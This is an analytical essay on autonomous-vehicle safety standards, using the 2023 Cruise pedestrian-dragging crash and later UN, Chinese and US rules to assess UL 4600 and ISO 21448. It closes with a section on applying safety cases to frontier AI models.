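Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The pedestrian was so low and so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

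The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for a better position. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

The car's failure to recognise her as a person made no difference at this stage, because Cruise had designed the software to treat any unidentified object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian after a collision. This precaution was sensible, but it did not help here, since the software had misjudged where she was.

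Koopman argues that the robotaxi, which waited a twentieth of a second before moving, should have waited for the remote staff. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane so quickly. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had told federal regulators it had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by mid-August. Pulling over addresses the problem of stranded cars, but with a person under the car it was the most dangerous thing the robotaxi could do, even though SAE International's term for the result, a "minimal risk condition", makes it sound safe.

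A Waymo car in Phoenix was also pulling over when it hit a utility pole, as *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) recounts. Its software had recognised the pole correctly but rated the damage from hitting it as low. The post advises testing every mode of operation, including the unusual ones in which a car ends a trip or recovers from a problem.

### An unknown scenario or a foreseeable one?

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore attributes the problem to functional insufficiencies, citing ISO 21448, which had been a full standard for 15 months when the crash happened. One weakness was that the collision software could get a person's position wrong when the sensors lacked a clear view of them. Cruise's later recall notice came close to stating the triggering condition, a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground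 in the path of the AV". The wrong map was a second weakness, and the car would not have moved without both.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". That is a fair description of the whole sequence, in which a Nissan threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. But the dragging did not depend on the Nissan, and people ending up under cars is an old hazard. A person who tripped in front of a robotaxi, or a child who had been crouching there, could have confused the collision software in the same way.

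Cruise's engineers had evidently thought about injured pedestrians, since they gave the software a more cautious response to frontal impacts. They knew that moving after a collision could be dangerous, but they seem to have missed that the safeguard could fail just when a person was under the car.

Area 3 of ISO 21448 covers unknown unsafe scenarios, including those that a developer could easily have identified but did not. The crash scenario probably belongs there, as one that was unknown but foreseeable. If someone at Cruise had found the weakness before the crash, it would belong in Area 2, which covers known unsafe scenarios. Neither investigation established whether anyone had, because both firms left Cruise's safety processes out of their scope.

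Finding the weakness would have taken more than a simple test. If engineers had put a dummy on the ground in front of a robotaxi in the outermost lane of a correctly mapped test track, the car might have hit the dummy, wrongly recorded a side impact, and stayed put because it was already in the outermost lane. It would then have passed a test that checked only whether it moved. The engineers would also have had to check where the software located the dummy, or repeat the test with errors in the map.

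### What Cruise had said about its safety

Before the crash, Cruise based its public case for safety on its organisation and its mileage. In a 2022 safety report, summarised by The Robot Report, Cruise described a company-wide safety management system, a way for employees to report concerns, and an Independent Safety Review Board. General Motors told investors that safety would be "the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion.

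In early 2023, Cruise celebrated its first million driverless miles and expected to double that total by the middle of the year. By the rule of three over r, a million miles without a particular kind of accident rules out only rates above three per million miles, so Cruise's record provided almost no evidence of how often its cars would trap people underneath them.

Cruise did not publish its safety case, so outsiders can't tell what it had argued about its cars moving after a collision. In early 2023, Deborah Prince, the chair of the UL 4600 panel, named Uber and Aurora as examples of companies with public safety cases. Cruise was also missing from the list of companies supporting UL 4600 in 2020. This is weak evidence about what Cruise did privately, since a company can use a standard without supporting it in public. But the crash can't be counted as the failure of a car known to conform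 to the standard.

### UL 4600 on what happens after a crash

UL revised the parts of UL 4600 on post-incident safety in March 2023, seven months before the crash. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) lists the changes, each of which has some bearing on what happened in San Francisco.

| Change in the third edition | Bearing on the crash |
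|---|---|
| "Emergency responder" replaces "first responder" | Fire crews had to reach Cruise's staff through the car itself and ask them to keep it still |
| Examples of other people who may be at the scene | A bystander called emergency services |
| Examples of how to put a crashed vehicle in a safe mode if it is in an unsafe position | The robotaxi had stopped in a traffic lane, on top of a person |
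| Hazards from activating or powering vehicle functions | The motor started again with her underneath |
| Educational materials and procedures for handling an incident safely | Cruise had a response plan but did not follow it |

Of the items in UL's list of changes, the hazard of powering a vehicle's functions after a crash most closely matches what happened. A developer who took it seriously would have asked who could be hurt if the wheels turned, including anyone under the car. But the list doesn't mention a trapped person, and a reader could easily think the item was about rescuers working near a vehicle that still has power. A company could also still have been working to the previous edition, though that edition already had revised requirements for object tracking. Those were relevant because the robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian before hitting her.

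The changes on procedures relate to the hours after the crash. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise called emergency services, even though one remote operator had seen a person "flung onto hood". Staff first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade the classification. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had abandoned its response plan because it was "too manually intensive".

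### A gap in the standards, or a failure to use them?

UL 4600 let developers decide when a car may move after hitting someone, as long as they could defend the decision. In March 2025, the industry consortium AVSC (2025) issued a best practice on how driverless vehicles should behave immediately after a crash, which suggests that its members found the existing documents too general. If UL 4600 had included an item on a person under the vehicle, developers would have had difficulty satisfying it with general remarks about pulling over.

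However, the gap was only one of detail. UL says that its lists are not exhaustive, so developers must still consider hazards that are not listed. ISO 21448 likewise requires developers to look for triggering conditions in everything the system is designed to do, which for Cruise's cars included stopping in the outermost lane.

The record more strongly supports a failure to apply the standards' methods, but mostly by inference from the result. A developer following either standard properly should have needed evidence that the collision software could locate a person on the ground. Cruise may never have asked for that evidence, an assessor may have accepted its argument too easily, or the car may have passed tests that used a correct map. The published reports don't show which of these happened, and each would mean a different lesson for the people who maintain the standards.

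The repair suggests that the technology of the time could handle the problem. On 7 November, five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary by the federal road-safety agency, Cruise said that the updated car "would have remained stationary". In ISO's terms, Cruise had restricted the function instead of waiting for better sensors.

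The evidence about how Cruise reacted to the crash is clearer. The car had dragged someone along a street, which contradicted any claim that it behaved safely after a collision. Under UL 4600, that was a reason to consider limiting operations. Vogt kept the fleet running and pointed to its overall safety record, but a good overall record would not have shown that the cars behaved safely after a collision.

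### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Several of them met that day with federal and state regulators and the mayor's office. According to Quinn Emanuel, they planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself", and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

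Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and so did a second report the following week. A deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft of the first report that didn't mention it. Reporters saw a video that stopped before the dragging. Meanwhile, senior staff concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. In Cruise's favour, the company sent NHTSA the full video within hours and openly discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. It could not determine which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department maintains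 that its version ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise also claimed that this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and Quinn Emanuel's report repeats the claim. But on 26 August, a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian at about 2 km/h, and an ambulance had taken the person away. NHTSA eventually counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries.

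On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. By January 2025, NHTSA had recorded that Cruise was no longer operating.

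Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 would have required Cruise to be frank with these officials. UL 4600 lets a developer keep its safety case private, and the duty to report a crash comes from the law, so a company could have an excellent safety case and still hide an accident from its regulator.

Koopman argues that the failure to communicate was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Regulators might well have been more patient if Cruise had told them everything on the first day. But the department listed the car's behaviour as a separate ground, so Cruise might have lost the permit even with full disclosure.

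## How governments have used the standards

California could suspend Cruise's permit because state law gave it that power. UL and ISO can't suspend permits or make a company show its safety case to a regulator, but governments can do both. Several governments now have rules for automated driving that address many of the same subjects as UL 4600 and ISO 21448, though it is harder to establish how much of those rules came from the standards.

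### Routes from a voluntary standard to law

Government use of a standard is easiest to document when a rule cites the standard, making some or all of it part of the rule. *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), a Chinese standard for automated driving systems, cites GB/T 43267-2023, the national standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The prefix GB/T marks a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one (GB), so this citation did not yet bind anyone.

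The citation includes the year, so only the 2023 edition counts, even if engineers later publish a better one. A citation without a year, such as the same document's reference to the track-testing standard GB/T 41798, always means the latest edition. The subject is still changing, so a dated citation ties the rule to a text that its writers may soon want to correct, but an undated one lets whoever revises the standard change the rule too.

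A national body can also issue an international standard as its own, as Britain did with the 2019 ISO text. China's SOTIF standard has the same title as ISO 21448, came out a year after it and covers the same hazards. A nationally adopted standard is still voluntary, but officials can later cite it in their own language and under a national number.

It is much harder to prove that governments copied concepts from the standards. The UN's new rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk, and ISO 21448 defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk. But Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, points out that "unreasonable risk" is also the test in the US Motor Vehicle Safety Act, so the shared phrase doesn't show who copied whom. The evidence is better for some of the UN's core definitions, such as that of the operational design domain (ODD),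 but it concerns standards other than UL 4600 and ISO 21448. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for companies that make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, found those definitions aligned with SAE's J3016 and ISO 26262.

Courts could also use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, as the law firm BLG expected them to do with UL 4600. So far the evidence for this is indirect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that safety cases, audit records and incident reports would together give American plaintiffs "an extensive evidentiary record". It asked the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, to prevent courts from treating a company's internal safety analyses as admissions.

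China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets courts order manufacturers to hand over a car's driving records when the cause of a crash is in dispute. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its compiler wrote with the help of language models, summarises the guidance. Driving records can show what the car did, but not what a careful developer would have done. UL 4600 could help establish that, because a lawyer could ask why a developer had skipped an item on the standard's lists. A developer that had addressed every item could cite those lists in its defence.

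### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, approved identical rules for automated driving systems in separate votes under two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, once one country approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to it, were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement. The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

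Under both agreements, the rules need a further step after the votes to become law. For the 1958 agreement, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, the text is now Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is then expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

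The law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the text took roughly ten years to finalise. UL published its standard two years after Wagner's talk.

In March 2026 a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A manufacturer has to meet three main duties:

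- It runs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk over the whole life of the driving system, and auditors check that system.
- It writes a safety case that describes the driving system, explains how it is meant to stay safe, and supports this with claims, arguments and evidence.
- It monitors its vehicles in service, promptly reports critical events to the authorities, and sends periodic reports on broader trends.

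Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has worked with UL 4600. But safety cases are older than UL 4600, so the resemblance does not prove that the UN's drafters took the idea from it. There is slightly more evidence that they drew on ISO 21448. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation lists it among four ISO standards whose obligations overlap substantially with the UN's requirements for safety management, and wants regulators to accept compliance with those standards wherever they cover the same subject. But manufacturers have an interest in finding as much overlap as possible, since it would save them work, and even substantial overlap would not prove that the drafters used ISO 21448.

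The trade group's comments also suggest that UL 4600 had not fully settled practice. The group supports safety cases in principle, but it complained that manufacturers had already organised their safety work differently from the structure of claims, arguments and evidence in the UN draft, and that reorganising it would be expensive. UL had published a standard built on that structure almost six years earlier.

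### Where the UN rules are stricter

The UN draft released for comment in January 2026 was more specific than UL 4600 on some points. For example, it required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", whereas UL 4600 lets the developer decide when the car may move. A robotaxi that followed the UN rule would not have dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco.

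The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that in much of the United States nobody with the authority to direct the car may arrive for some time. This is a reasonable worry when a car has had a minor bump and is blocking a fast lane at night. But a car should stay where it is if it can't tell whether somebody is underneath it, as Cruise's car could not. The rule protects the trapped person but causes some obstruction, which is probably the right tradeoff until the sensing improves.

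Another clause in the draft law required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The manufacturers' trade group called this unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and a car takes time to stop. It preferred a less strict duty to avoid unreasonable risk, and cited the voluntary standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as frameworks that take that approach.

### How good is a careful driver?

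UL 4600 sets no safety threshold that a vehicle must meet to pass. The UN rules appear to set one by requiring the driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but how clear that threshold is depends on how such a driver's safety is measured.

In an invented example, a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds covers 10.4 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, and stops just short of the child. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has only about 4 metres left to brake and hits the child at 42 km/h. An automated car that hit the child at 20 km/h would do worse than the first driver and much better than the second. Both drivers could fairly be called careful, since even an attentive person may need 1.5 seconds to respond to a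 surprise.

The UN's guidance seems unlikely to prescribe one way of defining a careful driver. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, with no single approach presumed better than another. The developer would still set the threshold for passing, as it does under UL 4600, but would have to set it with reference to a good driver and convince an authority.

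Both sides of the American debate consider this inadequate. Consumer Reports wrote that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation said that nobody can currently quantify it, and warned against making it law too early. In the meantime, Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards and independent checks, whereas the trade group would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure.

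### Standards written to support the law

Regulations have also begun to influence standards. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, and the trade group complained that the draft covered even the qualifications of individual staff but did not say how much validation was enough. In November 2026 ISO published a provisional standard, ISO/PAS 34506, on how to assess such simulators. It covers how well a simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how engineers use it. A manufacturer can offer the result of the assessment as evidence under Regulation No. 185 but must still meet the regulation's own requirements, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

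This division of labour is sensible. Governments decided that simulators must be credible, which took political agreement, and left engineers to work out how to judge credibility. ISO can also revise a provisional standard without another vote in Geneva.

The same approach may be harder to apply to end-to-end systems, in which one learned network does most of the driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan summarized views from governments and industry and reported that most considered Regulation No. 185 generally applicable to such systems and did not want to treat them as a special case. The discussion also covered retraining and unknown scenarios, and Japan proposed further work on explaining why such systems behave as they do. A regulator will have the same difficulty as the developer's engineers in finding the cause of a crash inside a single network.

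### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Manufacturers may not produce, sell or import vehicles that fail to comply.

China's standard is modeled most directly on the UN text. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). So the standard has a similar human benchmark, a "competent and attentive" driver, and similar duties to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life.

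The main difference is in the testing. Under the UN draft, an authority could choose whether to run its own tests on a vehicle. China's standard combines reviews of the company's safety management and safety documents with confirmatory tests by outside organisations on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists three recommended standards that the testers must follow. Because the mandatory standard depends on them, these recommended standards have in effect become part of the law, and they are the clearest Chinese example of that route.

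ISO 21448 is less directly connected to the new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which will replace the 2024 recommended standard that cited China's SOTIF text. That citation does not show which clauses of the new standard, if any, came from ISO. SOTIF vocabulary has certainly spread among Chinese engineers. In 2023 the China Society of Automotive Engineers published a two-part standard on the SOTIF of perception systems, whose first part covers how to analyse triggering conditions.

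There is less evidence that governments have used UL 4600. In June 2023 Deborah Prince said that China was adopting it as a national standard and that a Japanese research institute was studying it, according to UL Standards & Engagement. More than three years later, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists no issued national standard based on UL 4600. The guide is selective, so the project may have continued or ended without appearing in it. Prince's statement is therefore evidence only that China intended to adopt the standard.

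### Minimum distances and automatic suspensions

Some Chinese cities and districts have set fixed thresholds of a kind that neither standard contains. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, generally requires 15,000 km of road testing in the district before a company may test a given vehicle configuration with nobody in the driver's seat. The company must then complete 8,000 km of driverless testing before it may begin demonstrations. Each vehicle also needs 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration before a driverless commercial pilot.

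Driving 8,000 km without a collision shows with 95% confidence only that collisions happen less than once every 2,700 km or so, by the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that its cars match the German benchmark of one collision per 3.85 million km, a company would have to drive about 1,450 times as far without a collision. The Pingshan minimum can therefore exclude a plainly incompetent car, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a car is as safe as a human driver. Its advantage is that an official can check it in an afternoon, whereas a safety case takes longer to check.

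Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require a company testing or demonstrating driverless vehicles to send someone to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes. After certain serious crashes, the company must suspend the activity immediately and report the crash. UL 4600 leaves the decision to suspend to the developer, whereas a rule like Shanghai's would have taken it away from Cruise's chief executive.

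China may also give its national authorities stronger powers. In August 2026, its legislature published for comment a draft road-traffic law that would let them suspend or ban the use of an automated driving system that presented a road-safety risk. The law would also require that the vehicle be tested on whether it obeys traffic rules before a manufacturer could bring it to market.

### The United States federal government

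American law makes it difficult to require a safety case in a federal standard. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires federal standards to be objective, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. NHTSA enforces the rules afterwards, through investigations and recalls. A crash test fits this system better than a safety case because its result doesn't depend on who evaluates it.

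In December 2020 NHTSA published a notice on a possible safety framework for automated driving. NHTSA discussed UL 4600 and ISO 21448 in the notice and asked for comments, but did not require anyone to use either standard. It described safety assurance as "typically a process controlled and conducted by the manufacturer". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation still quotes this line as a reason not to regulate the process.

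NHTSA's next major proposal, in January 2025, was AV STEP, a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles. In it, the agency acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards did not yet exist. Much the same problem had led UL's panel to write a goal-based standard, and five years of work by the industry had not solved it.

By July 2026, NHTSA was planning to write such standards anyway. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ended. Morrison wanted manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complied, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The article links the plan to incidents in which Waymo's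 cars drove through construction zones and failed to stop for school buses.

In June the United States voted for UN rules that centre on a safety case, and in July its regulator announced that it would develop pass/fail tests. A country can require both, but pass/fail tests are a prescriptive approach that UL's panel had considered impractical. They may be more feasible now. In 2019 engineers had little idea which tests would track safety on the road, but by 2026 regulators had a list of mistakes that driverless cars had made repeatedly. A test of whether a car stops for a school bus is easy to justify after several cars have failed to do so, though it would do less to find new problems.

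Safety cases could still enter federal law another way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests that NHTSA could require companies to keep them as documentation, as it already does with certain records, without making them part of a vehicle standard. Officials could then examine them in an audit. The group opposes review before a vehicle goes on sale because NHTSA lacks the authority for it and, in the group's view, no government has enough experts to do it in the necessary depth. Consumer Reports argues in effect that a safety case nobody outside the company has to check could become a "documentation exercise". The history of the Nimrod supports this concern, but it also gives some support to the trade group's objection, because an outside reviewer without the time or skill to read the evidence would add little.

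Incident reporting is the part of federal practice that is already mandatory for developers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It sought to extend the requirement, with changes, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In a later notice, NHTSA described the changes as streamlining that reduces burdens and focuses on safety-critical information. It had received fourteen comments by then.

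Consumer Reports asked for more detail, including how many miles each company's systems had driven, whether a vehicle had left its ODD and whether remote staff were involved. Mileage seems the most valuable of these, because ten crashes in a million miles call for a very different response than ten in a hundred million. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation was more worried about trivial reports. The UN draft counted any injury that needed "medical attention", which the Alliance feared could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy.

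### California's powers

California issues permits for automated vehicles. Companies were already testing there and reporting their disengagements before ISO issued its provisional text or UL drafted its standard, so neither document influenced the permits or those reports.

The state's most important tool has been its power to withdraw permission. It has used this power against Cruise and, on freeways only, against Waymo. Neither outcome depended on whether the company conformed to a standard.

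Regulators' power to intervene after incidents makes some of the gaps in UL 4600 less serious. If a developer has set its own threshold too low, a regulator can act once the consequences are visible. But by then the incidents have already put people at risk, and the regulator may learn of them late. If officials had read a safety case beforehand, they might have known which behaviour to watch.

The arrangement also depends on federal law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to analyse how federal rules based on the UN text would override state rules, and it counts differences between states among the costs of doing business. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their authority. It cites its own December 2024 survey, in which 52% of American adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether automated vehicles may use their roads and 21% did not.

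### Completing the standards, or exposing their limits

The table compares the three sets of national and international rules. The first row gives the documented connection to UL 4600 or ISO 21448, and the other rows show what governments require or plan to require.

| | UN rules | China | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the two standards | Industry reports overlap with ISO 21448 | The standard's 2024 predecessor cited the Chinese SOTIF standard | A 2020 notice discussed both |
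| Safety case | Required | Required, as a file of safety documents | Not required |
| Driving tests | The manufacturer's own, plus optional tests by the authority | Tests by outside organisations; minimum distances in some places | NHTSA plans tests of specific behaviours |
| Human benchmark | Competent and careful driver | Competent and attentive driver | None |
| Outside audit | Of safety management and the safety case | Of safety management and the safety documents | None, since manufacturers certify themselves |
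| Incident reports | Prompt and periodic | National system in preparation | Certain crashes, since 2021 |
| Power to stop vehicles | Approval before sale | Ban on vehicles that don't comply; draft law adds suspension | Recalls after sale |

A defender of the standards could say that governments have completed the committees' work. Most of what governments added requires legal authority. Neither UL nor ISO can compel a company to report a crash or let auditors into its factory, so the absence of these duties from voluntary standards doesn't show that the committees disagreed about them. The standards also made lawmakers' work easier, since a regulator who asks for a safety case in 2026 can expect many developers to have one.

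A sceptic would argue that the governments' additions show where consensus ran out, citing the human benchmark and the driving tests. A committee needs no legal power to include either, but UL's panel left both out because its members had no agreed way to set them. Governments can overrule the remaining disagreement but can't supply the missing knowledge, which is why the UN's benchmark has no agreed measure and Pingshan's minimum distances are far too short to show that a car is safe. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, an article in the German trade publication Autohaus, called the UN's demands on driving ability modest.

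Each view is right about some of the additions. Audits, incident reports and powers of suspension complete the standards and address the weakness that the Cruise crash exposed most clearly, that a company could control what outsiders knew. The benchmark mostly moves an old disagreement into a legal text, but that has some value because a manufacturer must now defend its choice to an official who can refuse approval.

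Governments do not seem to regard the matter as settled either. In November 2026, the United States, China, the European Union and four other parties proposed work on amendments to Regulation No. 185, which had not yet taken effect. They expect at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

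## What carries over to general-purpose AI models

Developers of large language models face much the same problem as UL's panel did in 2019. Their most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, are already in wide use, but experts disagree about how to show that they are safe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most existing standards for AI risk address narrower systems. Some researchers have borrowed ideas from self-driving car safety, but others doubt that they will work for systems with such a wide range of uses.

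### What researchers have borrowed

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and that someone else review it. The paper drew on several industries, including nuclear power and aviation. It took the ideas of monitoring a system after release and using a human driver as a benchmark from Koopman's work on self-driving cars, and it cited Waymo's safety case as a precedent.

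The table sets their sketch of a safety case beside a typical one for a robotaxi.

| Part | Robotaxi | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Certain streets, speeds and weather | Open-ended use by anyone with a free online account |
| Objective | For example, at least as safe as a human driver | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Main argument | The car can handle the hazards in its domain | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
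| Evidence | Road, track and simulator tests | Tests for dangerous capabilities, experts' attempts to misuse the model, forecasts |

Nobody could confirm by observation alone that a model met that objective. Showing with 95% confidence that an event's yearly rate is below r takes about 3/r years without such an event, which here is about 30 million years. A safety case for the model would therefore have to rely on argument even more than a driverless car's does.

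Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop named UL 4600 among current efforts to define AI safety standards, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. That is true, but it doesn't show that the same safety methods will work for both. Whether they do depends more on where people use a system and what harm it can do.

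Koopman has mostly extended his work to embodied AI, which is machine learning that acts in the physical world through devices such as robotaxis, medical devices and household robots. He told a conference in June 2026 that "everyone is struggling" with the safety of such devices, as James (2026) reported. His newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, also covers harmful content from language models, but within a series on embodied AI.

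### Working as designed

The basic idea of ISO 21448, that a system can be dangerous while working exactly as its makers intended, carries over most easily. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers neglect this idea and often equate safety with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as a requirement like any other and says engineers still have to ask what harm a system could do if it met all its requirements.

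A language model that answers a chemistry question correctly is working as designed, even if the person asking wants to make a weapon. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) see a close parallel between the SOTIF approach of ISO 21448 and developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. The rest of the method is harder to transfer because it assumes that engineers know where the system will operate.

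### A model without a domain

Khlaaf argues that the risks of general-purpose models have been intractable to evaluate because the models lack an operational design domain (ODD). Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

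To define a domain for a model, Khlaaf lists five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, personal characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors then consider how entries from different categories might combine to cause harm. There are more than 100,000 combinations, counting only the main entries. Choosing one application, such as health, reduces this to about 6,400, which is still a lot of work but something a team could sort through.

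Buhl and colleagues accept a much wider scope. They acknowledge that assessing every risk scenario for a general-purpose model is virtually impossible, and that future safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead of general release. But they point out that developers have a commercial interest in keeping the scope wide.

McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to show that the same system needs different protections in different settings. In a care home, the robot has to limit the force it uses on frail people. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

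Car suppliers have a smaller version of this problem, because ISO 26262 lets them analyse a part before they know which car it will go into. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

One suggestion is to divide the safety case between the model's developer and the company that builds a product with it. The developer would make the safety argument for the general model and pass on what it knows about how the model fails. The company would then make the argument for its particular use. If the model performs badly in unfamiliar conditions, for example, a company using it in cars could check whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an accident.

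This is the best available reply to the objection that general-purpose models have no domain. It works for a ship's voyage planner or a hospital tool, although Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of established methods even there. But when someone uses a chatbot directly, there is no second company to write the other half of the safety case.

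Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, says that a safety case for an autonomous system has to state who prevents misuse and who handles a departure from the operating environment. A robotaxi can refuse a trip when it is snowing, but a chatbot has to work out from the conversation whether a use is forbidden, and users can lie about what they are doing.

### Arguments written after the fact

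Even with a clear domain, a safety case depends on the reasons behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most safety case proposals for frontier models justify a finished product, with the developer training the model, testing it, finding nothing unacceptable and then arguing that it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case early and let it influence the design. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one of the checks.

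Their criticism also applies to Buhl and colleagues' argument for safety cases, which rests partly on the record of safety cases in other industries. Developers can't rely on that record if they adopt the name but leave out the methods that produced it.

For a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, Feakins and colleagues would have the developer first consider what it could remove from the training data. The developer would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards for what remained, and record who had accepted the remaining risk and why.

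These steps seem worthwhile, but they may provide less assurance for a model than for an engine. Engineers know fairly well how a thicker blade affects the chance of a fracture. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A careful record of the training therefore shows that the developer took precautions, without showing how well they worked.

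Feakins and colleagues also answer critics who reject safety cases altogether. They report that Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's objection that people asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies to bad ones. But the Nimrod's safety case was bad even though it came from an industry with long experience of writing them.

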